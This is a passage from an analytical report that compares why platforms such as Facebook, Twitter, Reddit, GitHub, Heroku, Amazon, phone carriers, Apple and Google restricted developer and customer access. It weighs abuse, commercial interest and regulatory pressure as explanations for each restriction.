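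In November 2012, Mark Zuckerberg decided against charging for basic access. Apps would instead have to let people share their activity back to Facebook. Without that sharing, he wrote, an outside app "may be good for the world but it's not good for us." In the same email, he discussed charging developers for a way to invite a user's friends. He tied this to limiting the friend lists that apps received to friends who also used the app. Facebook announced that limit 17 months later as a privacy measure.

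Facebook also restricted competitors' access. When Twitter launched its video app Vine on 24 January 2013, a Facebook manager proposed cutting off Vine's access to friend lists that day, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Another executive wanted to remove access from all lifestyle apps "because we are ultimately competitive with all of them". Columbia Journalism Review quotes an internal document about a short list of "strategic competitors" that Zuckerberg had personally reviewed.

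In the most damaging email, from September 2013, a Facebook employee told colleagues to inform certain apps that they must spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertising "to maintain access to the data". The DCMS Committee took this as proof that the link between spending and access was by then "set in stone". The email does not show that any developer received or met such a demand. The Royal Bank of Canada's case is more concrete. When Facebook staff discussed giving the bank's app special access, they asked whether an advertising budget came with it, and were told that the campaign would probably be one of the largest of its kind ever run in Canada.

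Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) called the emails "cherrypicked". The company said it had considered making developers buy advertising but had kept the platform free, and that any extensions of the old access were short and meant to stop apps from breaking. It also dropped its rule against apps that copied its main functions, calling the rule out of date.

Facebook has a fair point about special access. The committee wrote that favoured companies kept full access to friends' data after the change, but its examples mostly concern lists of friends. Netflix could see all of a user's friends, and Lyft could see mutual friends. Facebook said such lists contained names and profile pictures, not the friends' private information. The committee also cites 5,200 apps with special access, but that number dates from November 2013, before Facebook had announced the restriction.

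Zuckerberg said Facebook had made the 2014 change to stop abusive apps. The committee didn't believe him, partly because Facebook could not name one business it had removed for a serious data breach. The committee concluded that Facebook acts only when a breach becomes public. That conclusion does not fit the 2014 change, which came 20 months before The Guardian's report. The FTC settlement could have prompted the change, but if so, Facebook took more than two years to respond.

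Commercial interest explains the planning and the treatment of rivals better than the other two explanations do. But it does not fully explain why Facebook abolished permissions such as "friends_photos", which developers valued highly and Facebook could have sold, so Spehar's account of surprised users is probably part of the explanation.

### Facebook's restrictions of 2018

Facebook was already tightening access again when the scandal broke. In November 2017, Facebook's *Marketing API v2.11* (2017) announced that apps now needed a public page's token to see who had commented on it. Related token rules took effect on 6 February 2018. On 30 January 2018, Facebook limited most event and group data to apps with an administrator's token, according to *Includes updated info on Event and Groups API Access* (2018). *Version 2.12* (2018) lists the affected data, including guest lists, group members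 and posts.

Facebook gave no reason for these changes. Bastos and Walker treat the early limits as part of a longer trend towards closing off data, and the dates support this view. But the January rules were not due to apply to all apps for 90 days, and by then Facebook had restricted access much further.

On 26 March 2018, Facebook began requiring review for access to friend lists (Facebook, 2018). The main restrictions came on 4 April. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) described them to the public, and *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (Archibong, 2018) gave developers the details. *Platform Product Changes* (Facebook, 2018) followed on 24 April, and *A Platform Update* (Archibong, 2018) announced another set on 2 July.

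| Date in 2018 | Data or function | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Events | Apps lost guest lists and wall posts. Even apps with earlier approval had to pass a new review. |
| 4 April | Groups | Apps lost member lists and the names attached to posts. They now needed approval from Facebook and from a group administrator. |
| 4 April | Pages | New apps needed approval. Existing apps had 90 days to apply once reviews resumed. |
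| 4 April | Personal data still on offer | Apps needed approval, under stricter terms, for check-ins, likes, photos, posts, videos, events and groups. |
| 4 April | Personal data withdrawn | No app could get religion, politics, relationships, education, work history, or records of exercise, reading, listening and viewing. |
| 4 April | Search | Apps could no longer search for people, pages, groups or events. Users could no longer find people by phone number or email address. |
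| 4 April | Instagram | Facebook brought forward the retirement of Instagram's older API. |
| 24 April | Posting for a user | New apps lost this function at once, and approved apps lost it on 1 August. |
| 2 July | Advertising | Developers had to pass a review before using the Marketing API, and its three tiers became two. |
| 2 July | Search for pages | The function returned, but only for apps that passed a review. |
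| 2 July | Media tools | Facebook scheduled its topic search and public figure tools for closure. |

Facebook also began cutting apps off from the data of anyone who had not used them for 90 days. According to its changelog, it stopped giving apps photos, videos and posts in which a user had tagged someone who did not use the app, a restriction closer to the original problem.

The evidence of abuse is strongest for Facebook's search function. People had entered phone numbers and email addresses to collect the matching profiles, and Schroepfer thought most Facebook users could have had their public profile copied this way. Facebook limited how many searches an account could make, but Zuckerberg said that some scrapers had cycled through hundreds of thousands of internet addresses to evade the limit. Closing the function had a downside, since searches by phone number or email address made up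 7% of all searches in Bangladesh.

Zuckerberg's reasoning about groups was more precautionary. He said it was "not unreasonable" to let someone use a group through an outside app, but that too many apps would have seen other people's content. Some of the July changes had little to do with abuse. Archibong introduced the changes as steps to protect people's information, but said several tools were closing because of low use.

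Liability and outside pressure best explain the timing. The danger from apps like Kogan's had fallen since 2015, but the possible cost to Facebook had risen sharply. The FTC opened a new investigation in March 2018, and in July 2019 it fined the company $5 billion.

### Twitter from 2012 to 2023

Twitter restricted its API in 2012 without any scandal. It announced version 1.1 on 16 August and gave two reasons, security and control over the product (Twitter, 2012). Outsiders had been able to copy public tweets at high speed while Twitter knew only their internet addresses, so every request would now have to identify the app that made it. Twitter also wanted a "consistent Twitter experience" wherever people saw tweets.

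The second aim led Twitter to limit client apps, which people used in place of Twitter's own app or website. A client needed Twitter's permission to have more than 100,000 users. One that was already larger could double in size before it had to stop accepting new users. Twitter published a chart showing that it wanted to encourage companies that analysed tweets or helped businesses reply to customers, and to limit apps that let ordinary people read and respond to tweets, such as Tweetbot.

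Nothing suggests that a client became more dangerous when it passed 100,000 users. Twitter could also identify every client under the new rules, which removed much of the security reason for capping them. The cap therefore fits the commercial explanation better, although the identification rule does fit the abuse explanation.

Twitter's 2018 developer application was a more plausible response to abuse. From 24 July, anyone who wanted access had to explain how they would use it, and Twitter checked whether the plan complied with its policies. Twitter said this would help keep out "spammy" and low-quality apps. VentureBeat's *Twitter removed 143,000 apps in the past 3 months* (2018) reports the April-to-June removals, which Twitter announced at the same time, and notes that Twitter did not specify which policies the apps had broken.

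BNN Bloomberg (2018) saw the application process as an attempt to avoid a scandal like Facebook's. That was probably one reason Twitter extended it to everyone. But Twitter had introduced the process in November 2017, before the outcry over Cambridge Analytica, for developers seeking its premium APIs. Twitter was already under political pressure when the chair of the DCMS Committee wrote to its chief executive about Russian-linked accounts on 3 November 2017. Unlike the 2012 cap, the application process did not single out competitors, and it affected the developers Twitter knew least about.

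Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In January 2023 the company blocked third-party client apps, saying it was enforcing "long-standing" rules. On 2 February it announced that free access to the API would end a week later. Hendrix (2023), in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*, pointed out that many of the organisations affected used the API in the public interest.

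Musk said that "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" were abusing the free API, because anyone could create 100,000 bots without paying or proving who they were. In posts reproduced by Social Media Today (2023), he proposed charging about $100 a month and checking identities. Gizmodo (2023), however, connected the charge with Twitter's debts, and TechRadar's *Twitter API no longer free as platform will begin charging, angering developers* put the debt from Musk's purchase at $12.5 billion.

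A fee can deter spammers, as Musk argued, but Fortune's *Bots can make Twitter a better place to be* (2023) reports that after complaints he promised a free "write-only" API for bots that posted good content. That made his explanation for the fee harder to accept, because spam bots mainly need to post. Twitter now charged for reading, which researchers, analysts and competing apps need to do. A fee per app is also a weak deterrent unless the company checks identities, because one app can post for many accounts.

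The March 2023 prices kept this pattern. Developers could post up to 1,500 tweets a month for free. For $100 a month they could also read 10,000, and large customers had to negotiate a price. Twitter later added a $5,000 tier that allowed a million reads.

Twitter, now called X, has since made it cheaper to read small numbers of posts. In February 2026 it began charging new developers by use, starting at half a cent for each post read, or $50 for 10,000 posts. It had already tightened its rules on AI in June 2025, when it prohibited developers from using its posts to train large AI models. Musk's AI company, xAI, had bought X three months earlier. X can still act against abuse at some commercial cost. In January 2026 it banned apps that paid people to post, blaming them for a flood of AI-written replies.

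### Reddit's prices and the moderators' protest

Reddit was much more open about wanting money. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told The New York Times that Reddit's conversations were valuable for training AI and that he saw no reason to give them to the world's largest companies for free.

Reddit set the price at $0.24 per 1,000 API requests. Christian Selig, who made a popular Reddit app called Apollo, calculated that the app's seven billion requests in the previous month would cost about $1.7 million, or $20 million a year. That was about $2.50 a month for each user, far more than he thought Reddit could be earning from them. Small non-commercial apps could still use the API for free at up to 100 requests a minute.

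On 12 June 2023, volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit forums to the public in protest. Many relied on outside apps because they found Reddit's own tools poor. Reddit exempted moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, but it kept the price for other apps and told moderators who kept their forums closed that it could replace them. Apollo and several similar apps shut down on 30 June.

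Of the three companies, Reddit fits the commercial explanation best. AI training explains why it started charging, but not why it charged Apollo so much, since Apollo displayed posts to people and did not train models. Reddit could have banned training in its terms and charged only the AI companies that wanted permission. A high price for all commercial use also moved readers to Reddit's own app, where Reddit could show them advertisements. The company was preparing to go public, and when it did in 2024, it disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total.

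In November 2025 Reddit went further and ended self-serve access. Developers, researchers and moderators must now describe their plans and get approval before using the API. Requiring approval lets Reddit keep out malicious bots, which a price alone does not do. It also helps protect the data Reddit sells, since an AI company can no longer collect posts through a series of small free accounts.

### European law restores some access

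The European Union has forced the largest platforms to restore some of the data access they cut off. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and gives researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and reaction counts. For data that is not public, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide it.

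The European Commission adopted detailed rules for non-public data in July 2025, and vetted researchers have been able to use them since 29 October 2025. A platform can object that it does not have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three grounds was researchers' access to data. The others were X's paid blue check marks and its advertising archive. The Commission found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X has challenged the decision in court.

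The Act makes platforms liable if they refuse access to qualifying researchers, even though researchers bring in no revenue. The threat of liability more often leads platforms to restrict access. The Act does not restore general-purpose access, so it does not help the makers of apps like Tweetbot or Apollo. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study risks to the EU that the Act covers.

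## What set off the restrictions in cloud computing, email and text messaging

Cloud hosts, email services and phone networks sell capacity, so abuse either raises their costs or makes their service worse. By contrast, when an app copied a Facebook user's photos, the harm fell on the user and cost Facebook almost nothing at first. A company that gives away computer time pays for every minute of it, whoever uses it. AI companies are in a similar position, because every answer a model gives uses computing power.

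### Mining cryptocurrency on free computers

A build service tests software each time a programmer changes the code, a practice called continuous integration (CI). It starts a temporary computer, runs the commands in a file that the programmer supplied, and reports whether the program still works. Travis CI, GitLab and GitHub all offered some of this service for free. The commands can be almost anything, so people could also use the free service as a general-purpose computer.

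Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by having computers run huge numbers of calculations. On a rented computer with an ordinary processor, the coins are worth far less than the rent, so a miner who paid the bill would lose money. On a free account, the miner keeps the coins and the service pays for the computer, so any income is profit.

Rising cryptocurrency prices made mining on free computers worthwhile. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* puts the value of all cryptocurrency at $190 billion in January 2020 and $2 trillion in April 2021. It describes a miner, apparently in Vietnam, who was making about $2.50 a month from each free computer. Running sixty at once would bring in $150 a month, which LayerCI considered equivalent to full-time pay there.

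The best-known estimate of the waste comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes an operation with more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 900 at a build service called Buddy and 2,000 at Heroku. GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes a month on a two-core machine. Sysdig estimated that the miner would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and that the same computing would cost about $103,000 at the cheapest paid rate for an Ubuntu machine. The miner would therefore use roughly $750 of GitHub's service for every dollar earned.

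That ratio is too high as a measure of GitHub's loss, because the $103,000 is what a customer would have paid and GitHub's own cost was presumably much lower. The scale is also hypothetical. Sysdig valued a free GitHub account at $15 a month and the others at $7 to $10, so the accounts it actually found would have used $20,000 to $30,000 of service a month, most of it Heroku's.

Sysdig published a different ratio the same year in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, where Lang (2022) estimated that victims paid $53 for every dollar a group called TeamTNT mined. TeamTNT broke into servers that other people were renting, so those customers got the bill. Much of the gap between the two ratios comes from the prices Sysdig used. It put the cost of mining one coin of the cryptocurrency Monero at about $11,000 on Amazon's ordinary servers and at more than $100,000 on the free accounts.

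Ordinary sign-up checks did little to stop the operation Morin describes. Its software changed its internet address before opening an account and moved the mouse in a real browser. It also had its own mail server to receive confirmation emails, and tools for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

### How four companies responded

Travis CI had let public projects, whose code anyone can read, run builds for free with no cap on total use. In November 2020 it replaced this with a one-time allotment of 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes on Linux. Open-source projects could ask for more, and staff would decide each case. Travis CI's *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020) blamed "significant abuse" by cryptocurrency miners and others, who were filling the build queues and slowing everyone's builds.

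The same announcement introduced separate charges for building on Apple computers and new plans for heavy users, neither of which had much to do with miners. Travis CI was also under commercial pressure. *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench*, a timeline by the open-source developer Geerling, notes that GitHub launched a rival service in October 2018, that the software company Idera bought Travis CI three months later, and that Travis CI then laid off many of its engineers. Abuse probably explains why the free builds had to change, but a company with more money and staff might have kept more of them.

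In October 2021 Travis CI also began asking new trial users, except open-source users, for a payment card. It placed a temporary one-dollar hold on each card to check that it was real.

GitLab had introduced a similar check five months earlier, on 17 May 2021, requiring new free users to give a card number before they could run builds on its computers. GitLab (2021) said mining was raising its costs, causing intermittent slowdowns and forcing its teams to work around the clock. It expected the check to make abuse "more difficult and expensive", but not to end it. GitLab had already cut its free builds in September 2020, citing "usage", according to LayerCI.

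GitLab exempted existing users, paying customers, members of its education and open-source programmes, and anyone who ran builds on their own computer from the card check. In July 2021 it capped free builds for new public projects at 50,000 minutes, and in January 2022 it dropped the card check for users who still had unused build time they had bought.

A card check is only useful if the company notices when a card is reused. When mining rose again later in 2021, GitLab staff proposed storing enough information about each card to link the accounts opened with it. A valid card does not guarantee payment either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the miners Sysdig had identified also ran up bills at several cloud platforms and refused to pay.

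GitHub had a different problem, because miners were using other people's projects. On GitHub, anyone can copy a public project, change the copy and propose the change to the project's maintainers. GitHub Actions, its build service, automatically tested the proposal as part of the original project. Miners put mining commands in their proposals, and GitHub sometimes blocked the maintainers' accounts for the mining.

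In April 2021, GitHub began directing its penalties at the account that made the copy, and stopped running builds for first-time contributors until a maintainer approved them (GitHub, 2021). GitHub said abuse had grown as cryptocurrency prices rose, and that it had spent "thousands of hours" fighting it. That July, after complaints, GitHub gave maintainers more control over when they had to approve a build.

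Requiring maintainers' approval did not stop miners who used their own projects, as those Sysdig found in 2022 did. GitHub nevertheless kept its free minutes. It belonged to Microsoft, which could afford the waste, and free builds helped attract programmers to a fairly new product. GitHub kept adding checks instead of closing the service. In July 2026 it began holding malicious-looking builds on public projects until someone with authority over the project approved them.

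Heroku went furthest, announcing in August 2022 that it would end its free plans from 28 November. Running an app would then cost at least $7 a month. Heroku said its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" fighting fraud and abuse of the free plans. It also said it was now prioritizing customers who were betting "projects, careers, and businesses" on its service.

The 2,000 abusive Heroku accounts that Sysdig found confirm that the abuse was real, but Heroku could have used a milder measure, the card check that GitLab and Travis CI already required. Instead, it decided to charge every hobbyist, while offering credits to selected open-source projects and planning a programme for students and nonprofits. By then its owner, Salesforce, seems to have seen little value in free users.

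Abuse explains these restrictions better than it explains those at Facebook, Twitter or Reddit. Several companies with different owners acted within two years of each other, as the rewards of cryptocurrency mining rose, and no new law required them to. They also restricted the function that miners were using. Commercial interest better explains how far each company went, since GitHub, which gained most from free users, restricted them least.

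### Email and the blocked port

Internet traffic to a computer goes to numbered ports, and mail servers use port 25 to pass messages to one another. A server receiving mail on this port usually accepts connections from unknown servers, so it relies heavily on the reputation of the sender's internet address. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of addresses that have sent spam, and many mail servers refuse messages from the listed addresses.

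This makes spam damaging for a cloud host. A spammer can rent a server for a few dollars, send mail until the server's address appears on a blocklist, and then abandon the server. The host then rents the same address to someone else, whose invoices and password resets go undelivered. If the problem continues, a blocklist may cover a whole range of the host's addresses, including those of customers who never sent spam.

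Most large hosts therefore block outgoing traffic on port 25 by default. Amazon will lift the block if a customer explains what the mail is for. Since November 2017, Microsoft has let new servers send mail directly only under certain contracts, mainly those held by large businesses. Other customers can still send mail by logging in to a specialist service on a different port, usually 587. That service then has to deal with any complaints.

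Amazon's Simple Email Service gives access in stages. A new account starts in a "sandbox", where it can send at most 200 messages a day and one per second, and only to addresses whose owners have confirmed them or to Amazon's test addresses. This lets programmers build and test an entire product while preventing spammers from emailing strangers.

To leave the sandbox, the customer describes the mail they plan to send and how they will handle complaints. Amazon's staff usually answer within a day. An approved account gets a higher daily limit. Amazon raises that limit further on request, or as the customer sends more mail that people want. Amazon reviews an account if 5% of its messages bounce or if recipients mark 0.1% of them as spam, and may suspend it if bounces reach 10% or spam complaints reach 0.5%.

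A company knows least about customers on their first day, so a single check at sign-up is not enough. Graduated access like this limits the damage customers can do before they have a record, and the company can withdraw access later if that record gets worse. Amazon's sandbox protects the reputation of addresses that many customers share. Little money is at stake, since 200 messages cost about two cents at Amazon's usual price.

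Amazon's customers can use a competing mail service through port 587 without asking permission, which suggests that Amazon didn't block port 25 to push them towards its own mail service.

### Text messages and the registration of every campaign

American phone carriers once expected businesses to send bulk texts from a short code, a number of five or six digits that costs $500 to $1,000 a month. Carriers reviewed the planned messages beforehand, which took weeks. From 2010, Twilio let software send texts from an ordinary ten-digit number for about a dollar a month plus a small charge for each message, with no review. This made bulk texting affordable for small businesses that wanted to send appointment reminders and login codes, and also for spammers.

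Carriers had meant ten-digit numbers for people texting each other, and earned little when businesses used them. In 2015 Twilio asked the US communications regulator, the FCC, to treat texts like phone calls, which would have limited the carriers' power to block them. The FCC refused in December 2018, arguing that carriers needed freedom to fight spam. The refusal left Twilio's customers dependent on the carriers' terms.

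Verizon introduced an official route for business texts from ten-digit numbers around the start of 2020, and AT&T and T-Mobile followed in 2021. To register, a business first gives its legal name, address and tax number to The Campaign Registry, a private company that keeps the records. The business then registers each purpose for which it sends texts, called a campaign, with sample messages and an explanation of how recipients agreed to get them. A clinic that sends both reminders and advertisements may need two campaigns.

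Approved businesses get different levels of access. T-Mobile's daily limits, for example, range from 2,000 messages for businesses with low trust scores to 200,000 for those with the highest.

Carriers began by charging more for unregistered texts and filtering them more heavily. During the summer of 2023 Twilio blocked a growing share of them, and from September it blocked them all. Twilio's customers then paid $4 to register as a small sender, or $44 with fuller vetting. They also paid $15 to have each campaign reviewed and between $1.50 and $10 a month to keep it active. Carriers charged a fraction of a cent more for each text. A small sender with one campaign at the lowest rate would pay $37 in the first year before sending anything.

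The fees suggest that spam was only part of the motive, since carriers now made money from messages that had earned them little. But carriers could have collected the fees without reading sample messages or asking about consent. Carriers also made intermediaries bear some of the cost of abuse. From 2024, T-Mobile charged messaging companies $2,000 for a phishing violation, which they could pass on to the customer responsible.

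Government pressure mattered less here than the carriers' own rules. The FCC had let carriers block texts but had not told them to register businesses. It first required them to block some texts in March 2023, when registration was well under way. Those rules covered texts from numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned ones.

### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

The US government also wanted cloud hosts to check identities, for national security reasons. Foreign hackers can rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud hosts to verify their foreign customers. LexBlog reported that the department had 180 days to do so but that the Biden administration might take longer, which it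 did.

The department asked for comments in September 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export control agency. It published a draft rule on 29 January 2024, three years after the order. The draft, the bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required every American host to run a customer identification programme, similar to the know-your-customer checks at banks. Although the rule concerned foreign customers, hosts would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign.

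The rules would have applied to free services. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) notes that the definition covered "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", which miners had been using. According to JD Supra, a host that could not verify a customer would have had to refuse the account, allow limited access while it kept trying, or close the account. It would also have needed a way to help legitimate customers who had failed the check by mistake. The government could also have restricted access for particular foreign users through what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "special measures".

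The draft also covered AI, before AI companies began checking some users' identities themselves. Hosts would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Hosts generally don't look at what their customers compute, so the i2Coalition, writing for the industry in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked that hosts be allowed to rely on what customers told them. That would have made compliance easier, but customers could have lied to avoid being reported.

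In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF agreed with the government that foreign hackers should not be able to exploit American servers but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The evidence from mining gives that view some support, since people who can automate thousands of sign-ups can probably also obtain stolen identities. The checks would still have made each new account more expensive.

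The rule appears never to have become final. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* lists no developments after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* describes the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that the AI reporting requirement was based on. Almost six years after the first order, American hosts still seem to have no general legal duty to verify their customers' identities.

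The government instead adopted a narrower rule about advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the Commerce Department had not counted renting out computing power as an export. A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to prevent this.

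The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

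Data centres with large customers therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns those customers. The rule does little about the hackers who prompted the 2021 order, because they may need only one cheap server.

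## What set off the restrictions in app stores and on phones

A malicious app mostly harms the person who installs it, for example by stealing the login codes that a bank sends by text. Apple and Google bear little of this harm, unlike a cloud host when people mine cryptocurrency on its free computers. Even so, they have tightened their control over apps in stages, first screening them for malicious code and then limiting which ones could reach sensitive data such as text messages. Google is now also asking almost every Android developer for identification, including those who have never used its store.

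### Apple's checks on software from outside its store

Apple has reviewed every app in the iPhone's App Store since the store opened in 2008, and for years it didn't let ordinary users get apps anywhere else. Apple's *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* argues that if the iPhone allowed sideloading (installing apps from outside the official store), criminals would imitate the App Store to trick people into doing it. Apple also takes a commission of up to 30% on many purchases in iPhone apps, so it would have a reason to forbid other stores even if they were safe.

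The Mac is a better test of Apple's motives, because people can download Mac programs from any website and Apple earns no commission on those downloads. In 2018 Apple introduced notarization for these programs. A developer pays $99 a year for an Apple account, signs the program with a certificate that identifies them, and uploads it to Apple. Apple's computers scan it for malicious code, usually within minutes, and issue an electronic ticket if they find none.

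When someone first opens the program, the Mac checks for the ticket. Since the 2019 version of macOS, Macs have by default blocked new programs without one, though the user can override this in the settings. If Apple later finds that a program is malicious, it can cancel the ticket, and Macs will stop opening the program.

Apple does not judge a Mac program's content or business model during notarization, and competitors' programs pass like any others. Security is therefore a much more likely reason for notarization than commercial interest.

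Notarization has not solved the Mac's malware problem, at least by Apple's account. In 2021, during Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple over the App Store, the judge asked Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, why the Mac could have several app stores and the iPhone could not. According to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*, he replied that there was "a level of malware on the Mac that we don't find acceptable". Federighi was defending Apple's control of iPhone apps, so he had reason to make the Mac sound dangerous.

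European law has since forced Apple to allow other iPhone app stores in the EU. In March 2024 Apple extended notarization to the apps in those stores, with some human checks as well as automatic ones.

### Facebook's enterprise certificate

Apple had long made one large exception to its review of iPhone apps. For $299 a year, a company could get an enterprise certificate, which let it give its own employees apps that Apple had not reviewed. A bank, for example, could build an app for its branch staff without publishing it. Companies had to agree not to distribute these apps to the public.

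On 29 January 2019 TechCrunch reported that since 2016 Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app called Facebook Research. The app sent their phones' internet traffic through Facebook's servers and could read much of what was normally encrypted. Such data can reveal which rival apps are becoming popular. Five months earlier Facebook had withdrawn a similar app, Onavo Protect, from the App Store after Apple objected to its data collection.

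Apple cancelled Facebook's certificate the day after the report. Facebook had used the same certificate for its internal iPhone apps, so its employees also lost test versions of Instagram and the apps they used for shuttle buses and lunch menus. Apple then cancelled Google's certificate over a similar research app. It restored both companies' certificates within two days. Apple has since limited the enterprise programme to organisations with at least 100 employees, and it interviews applicants.

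Facebook had broken a clear rule, so abuse explains this restriction best. But the app had been running for about three years and Apple acted within a day of the news, which suggests that publicity prompted Apple to act when it did. Commercial rivalry is a weaker explanation, since Apple treated two companies alike and quickly restored access for both.

Once a platform ties apps to a developer's identity, it can punish the developer as well as the app. Apple, for example, cancelled a single certificate and disabled many harmless apps along with the offending one.

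### Google's limits on texts, call logs and Gmail

In early 2018 Google began Project Strobe, a review of how much data outside developers could get from Google accounts and Android phones. On 8 October it announced the results and disclosed a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had let apps read profile details users had not made public. Google said the flaw might have exposed up to 500,000 accounts, and that up to 438 apps could have used the faulty API. It had found no sign of misuse, but it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks.

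Google said it was closing the consumer version of Google+ because of the flaw and low usage. The Wall Street Journal revealed the same day that Google had found the flaw in March and not disclosed it. An internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention and comparisons with the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

The review also led to limits on access to text messages and call logs. Until then, an Android app could read both if the user tapped "allow", so a malicious game with that permission could steal a login code texted by a bank. From January 2019 Google removed apps from Google Play, its app store, if they asked for these permissions without an approved reason. An app generally had to be the phone's default app for calls or texts, though Google made exceptions for some others, such as backup apps. Apps that only needed to receive their own login codes could use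 a separate function that gave them only those messages.

Google also restricted apps that read Gmail. In July 2018 The Wall Street Journal had reported that employees of some software companies were reading users' emails. Staff at the marketing company Return Path had read about 8,000 emails to help train its software. Under Google's new rules, an app could access Gmail only for purposes such as displaying, backing up or organising email, and its maker could not use the messages to target advertisements.

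If an app stored Gmail data on its developer's servers, the developer also had to pay an outside firm $15,000 to $75,000 or more for a yearly security assessment. The assessors tried to break into the app's systems and checked that it deleted data when users asked.

Outside pressure explains the Gmail rules best. A newspaper had embarrassed Google, and that May the EU's new data protection law had raised the possible penalties for mishandling personal data. A desire to limit competition is a weaker explanation, because the rules burdened competing email apps but didn't shut them out, which would have benefited Google more.

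The limit on access to texts and call logs fits the abuse explanation better. Stealing login codes from texts was a well-known fraud, and Google had little to gain commercially from keeping other apps out of people's call logs. However, the limit applied only to apps on Google Play, so apps from elsewhere could still ask for the same permissions.

### Browser extensions

Google also limited what extensions could do in its Chrome browser. Extensions used to be able to examine each request the browser made and decide on the spot whether to block it, which is how ad blockers such as uBlock Origin worked. Manifest V3, a set of rules that Google proposed in 2018 and finished imposing in 2025, ended this for most users. Extensions must now give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance, which Chrome applies. They also may no longer download and run code that Google has not had a chance to review.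 Google argued that extensions that examine every request can spy on everything a person does online. It said in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used this function, but did not say how many legitimate ones did. Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, objected that fixed lists of limited length would weaken ad blockers. Critics also pointed out that extensions could still watch requests under the new rules and had lost only the ability to block them on the spot.

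The ban on unreviewed code is clearly a security measure. Google's decision to stop extensions from blocking web requests, while still letting them watch those requests, is better explained by commercial interest, because Google earns most of its money from advertising. Still, Google raised the limits on blocking lists after complaints, and simpler ad blockers continue to work in Chrome. Google had both motives throughout those seven years, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

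### Google's plan to identify Android developers

Fraudsters could avoid Google Play's rules by persuading people to install an app from outside the store. In February 2024 Google began a trial in Singapore in which phones blocked apps that came from browsers, messages or file managers if those apps asked for permissions that fraudsters often abuse, such as reading texts.

On 25 August 2025, Google announced a much broader rule. Every app would need a verified developer before people could install it on a certified Android device, which is one that comes with Google's services (Frey, 2025, *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*). Certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to an estimate cited by The Hacker News (2026).

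To register, a developer must show government identification and pay $25, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). The developer must also list their apps and prove that they hold the key used to sign them.

Frey compares this to an airport ID check, which confirms who a traveller is but does not search the luggage. The main targets are repeat offenders. When Google takes down a malicious app, its anonymous maker can release another the next day. If Google knows who the maker is, it can refuse that person's next app.

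Google had already tried identity checks in its own store. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* (2025) notes that since 31 August 2023 Google Play had required a D-U-N-S number, which identifies a business. Frey writes that checks in the store had helped stop fraud and malware, but gives no figures.

#### Google's evidence on malware

Frey's main evidence was that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. By March 2026 Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times. Neither post says whether Google counted apps, installations or infected phones, or whether it adjusted for the number of apps from each source.

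The size of the difference could depend heavily on how it is measured. In its security report for 2018, Google counted devices and found a much smaller difference. It detected harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and on about 0.6%, or eight times the rate, of devices that installed apps from elsewhere.

Google says that over 95% of installations from the major malware families associated with financial fraud came from sources like browsers, messaging apps and file managers. Play Protect, Google's scanner for apps from any source, found more than 13 million new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Google Stops Malicious Apps With 'AI-Powered Threat Detection' and Continuous Scanning*. Google reports more than 27 million for 2025.

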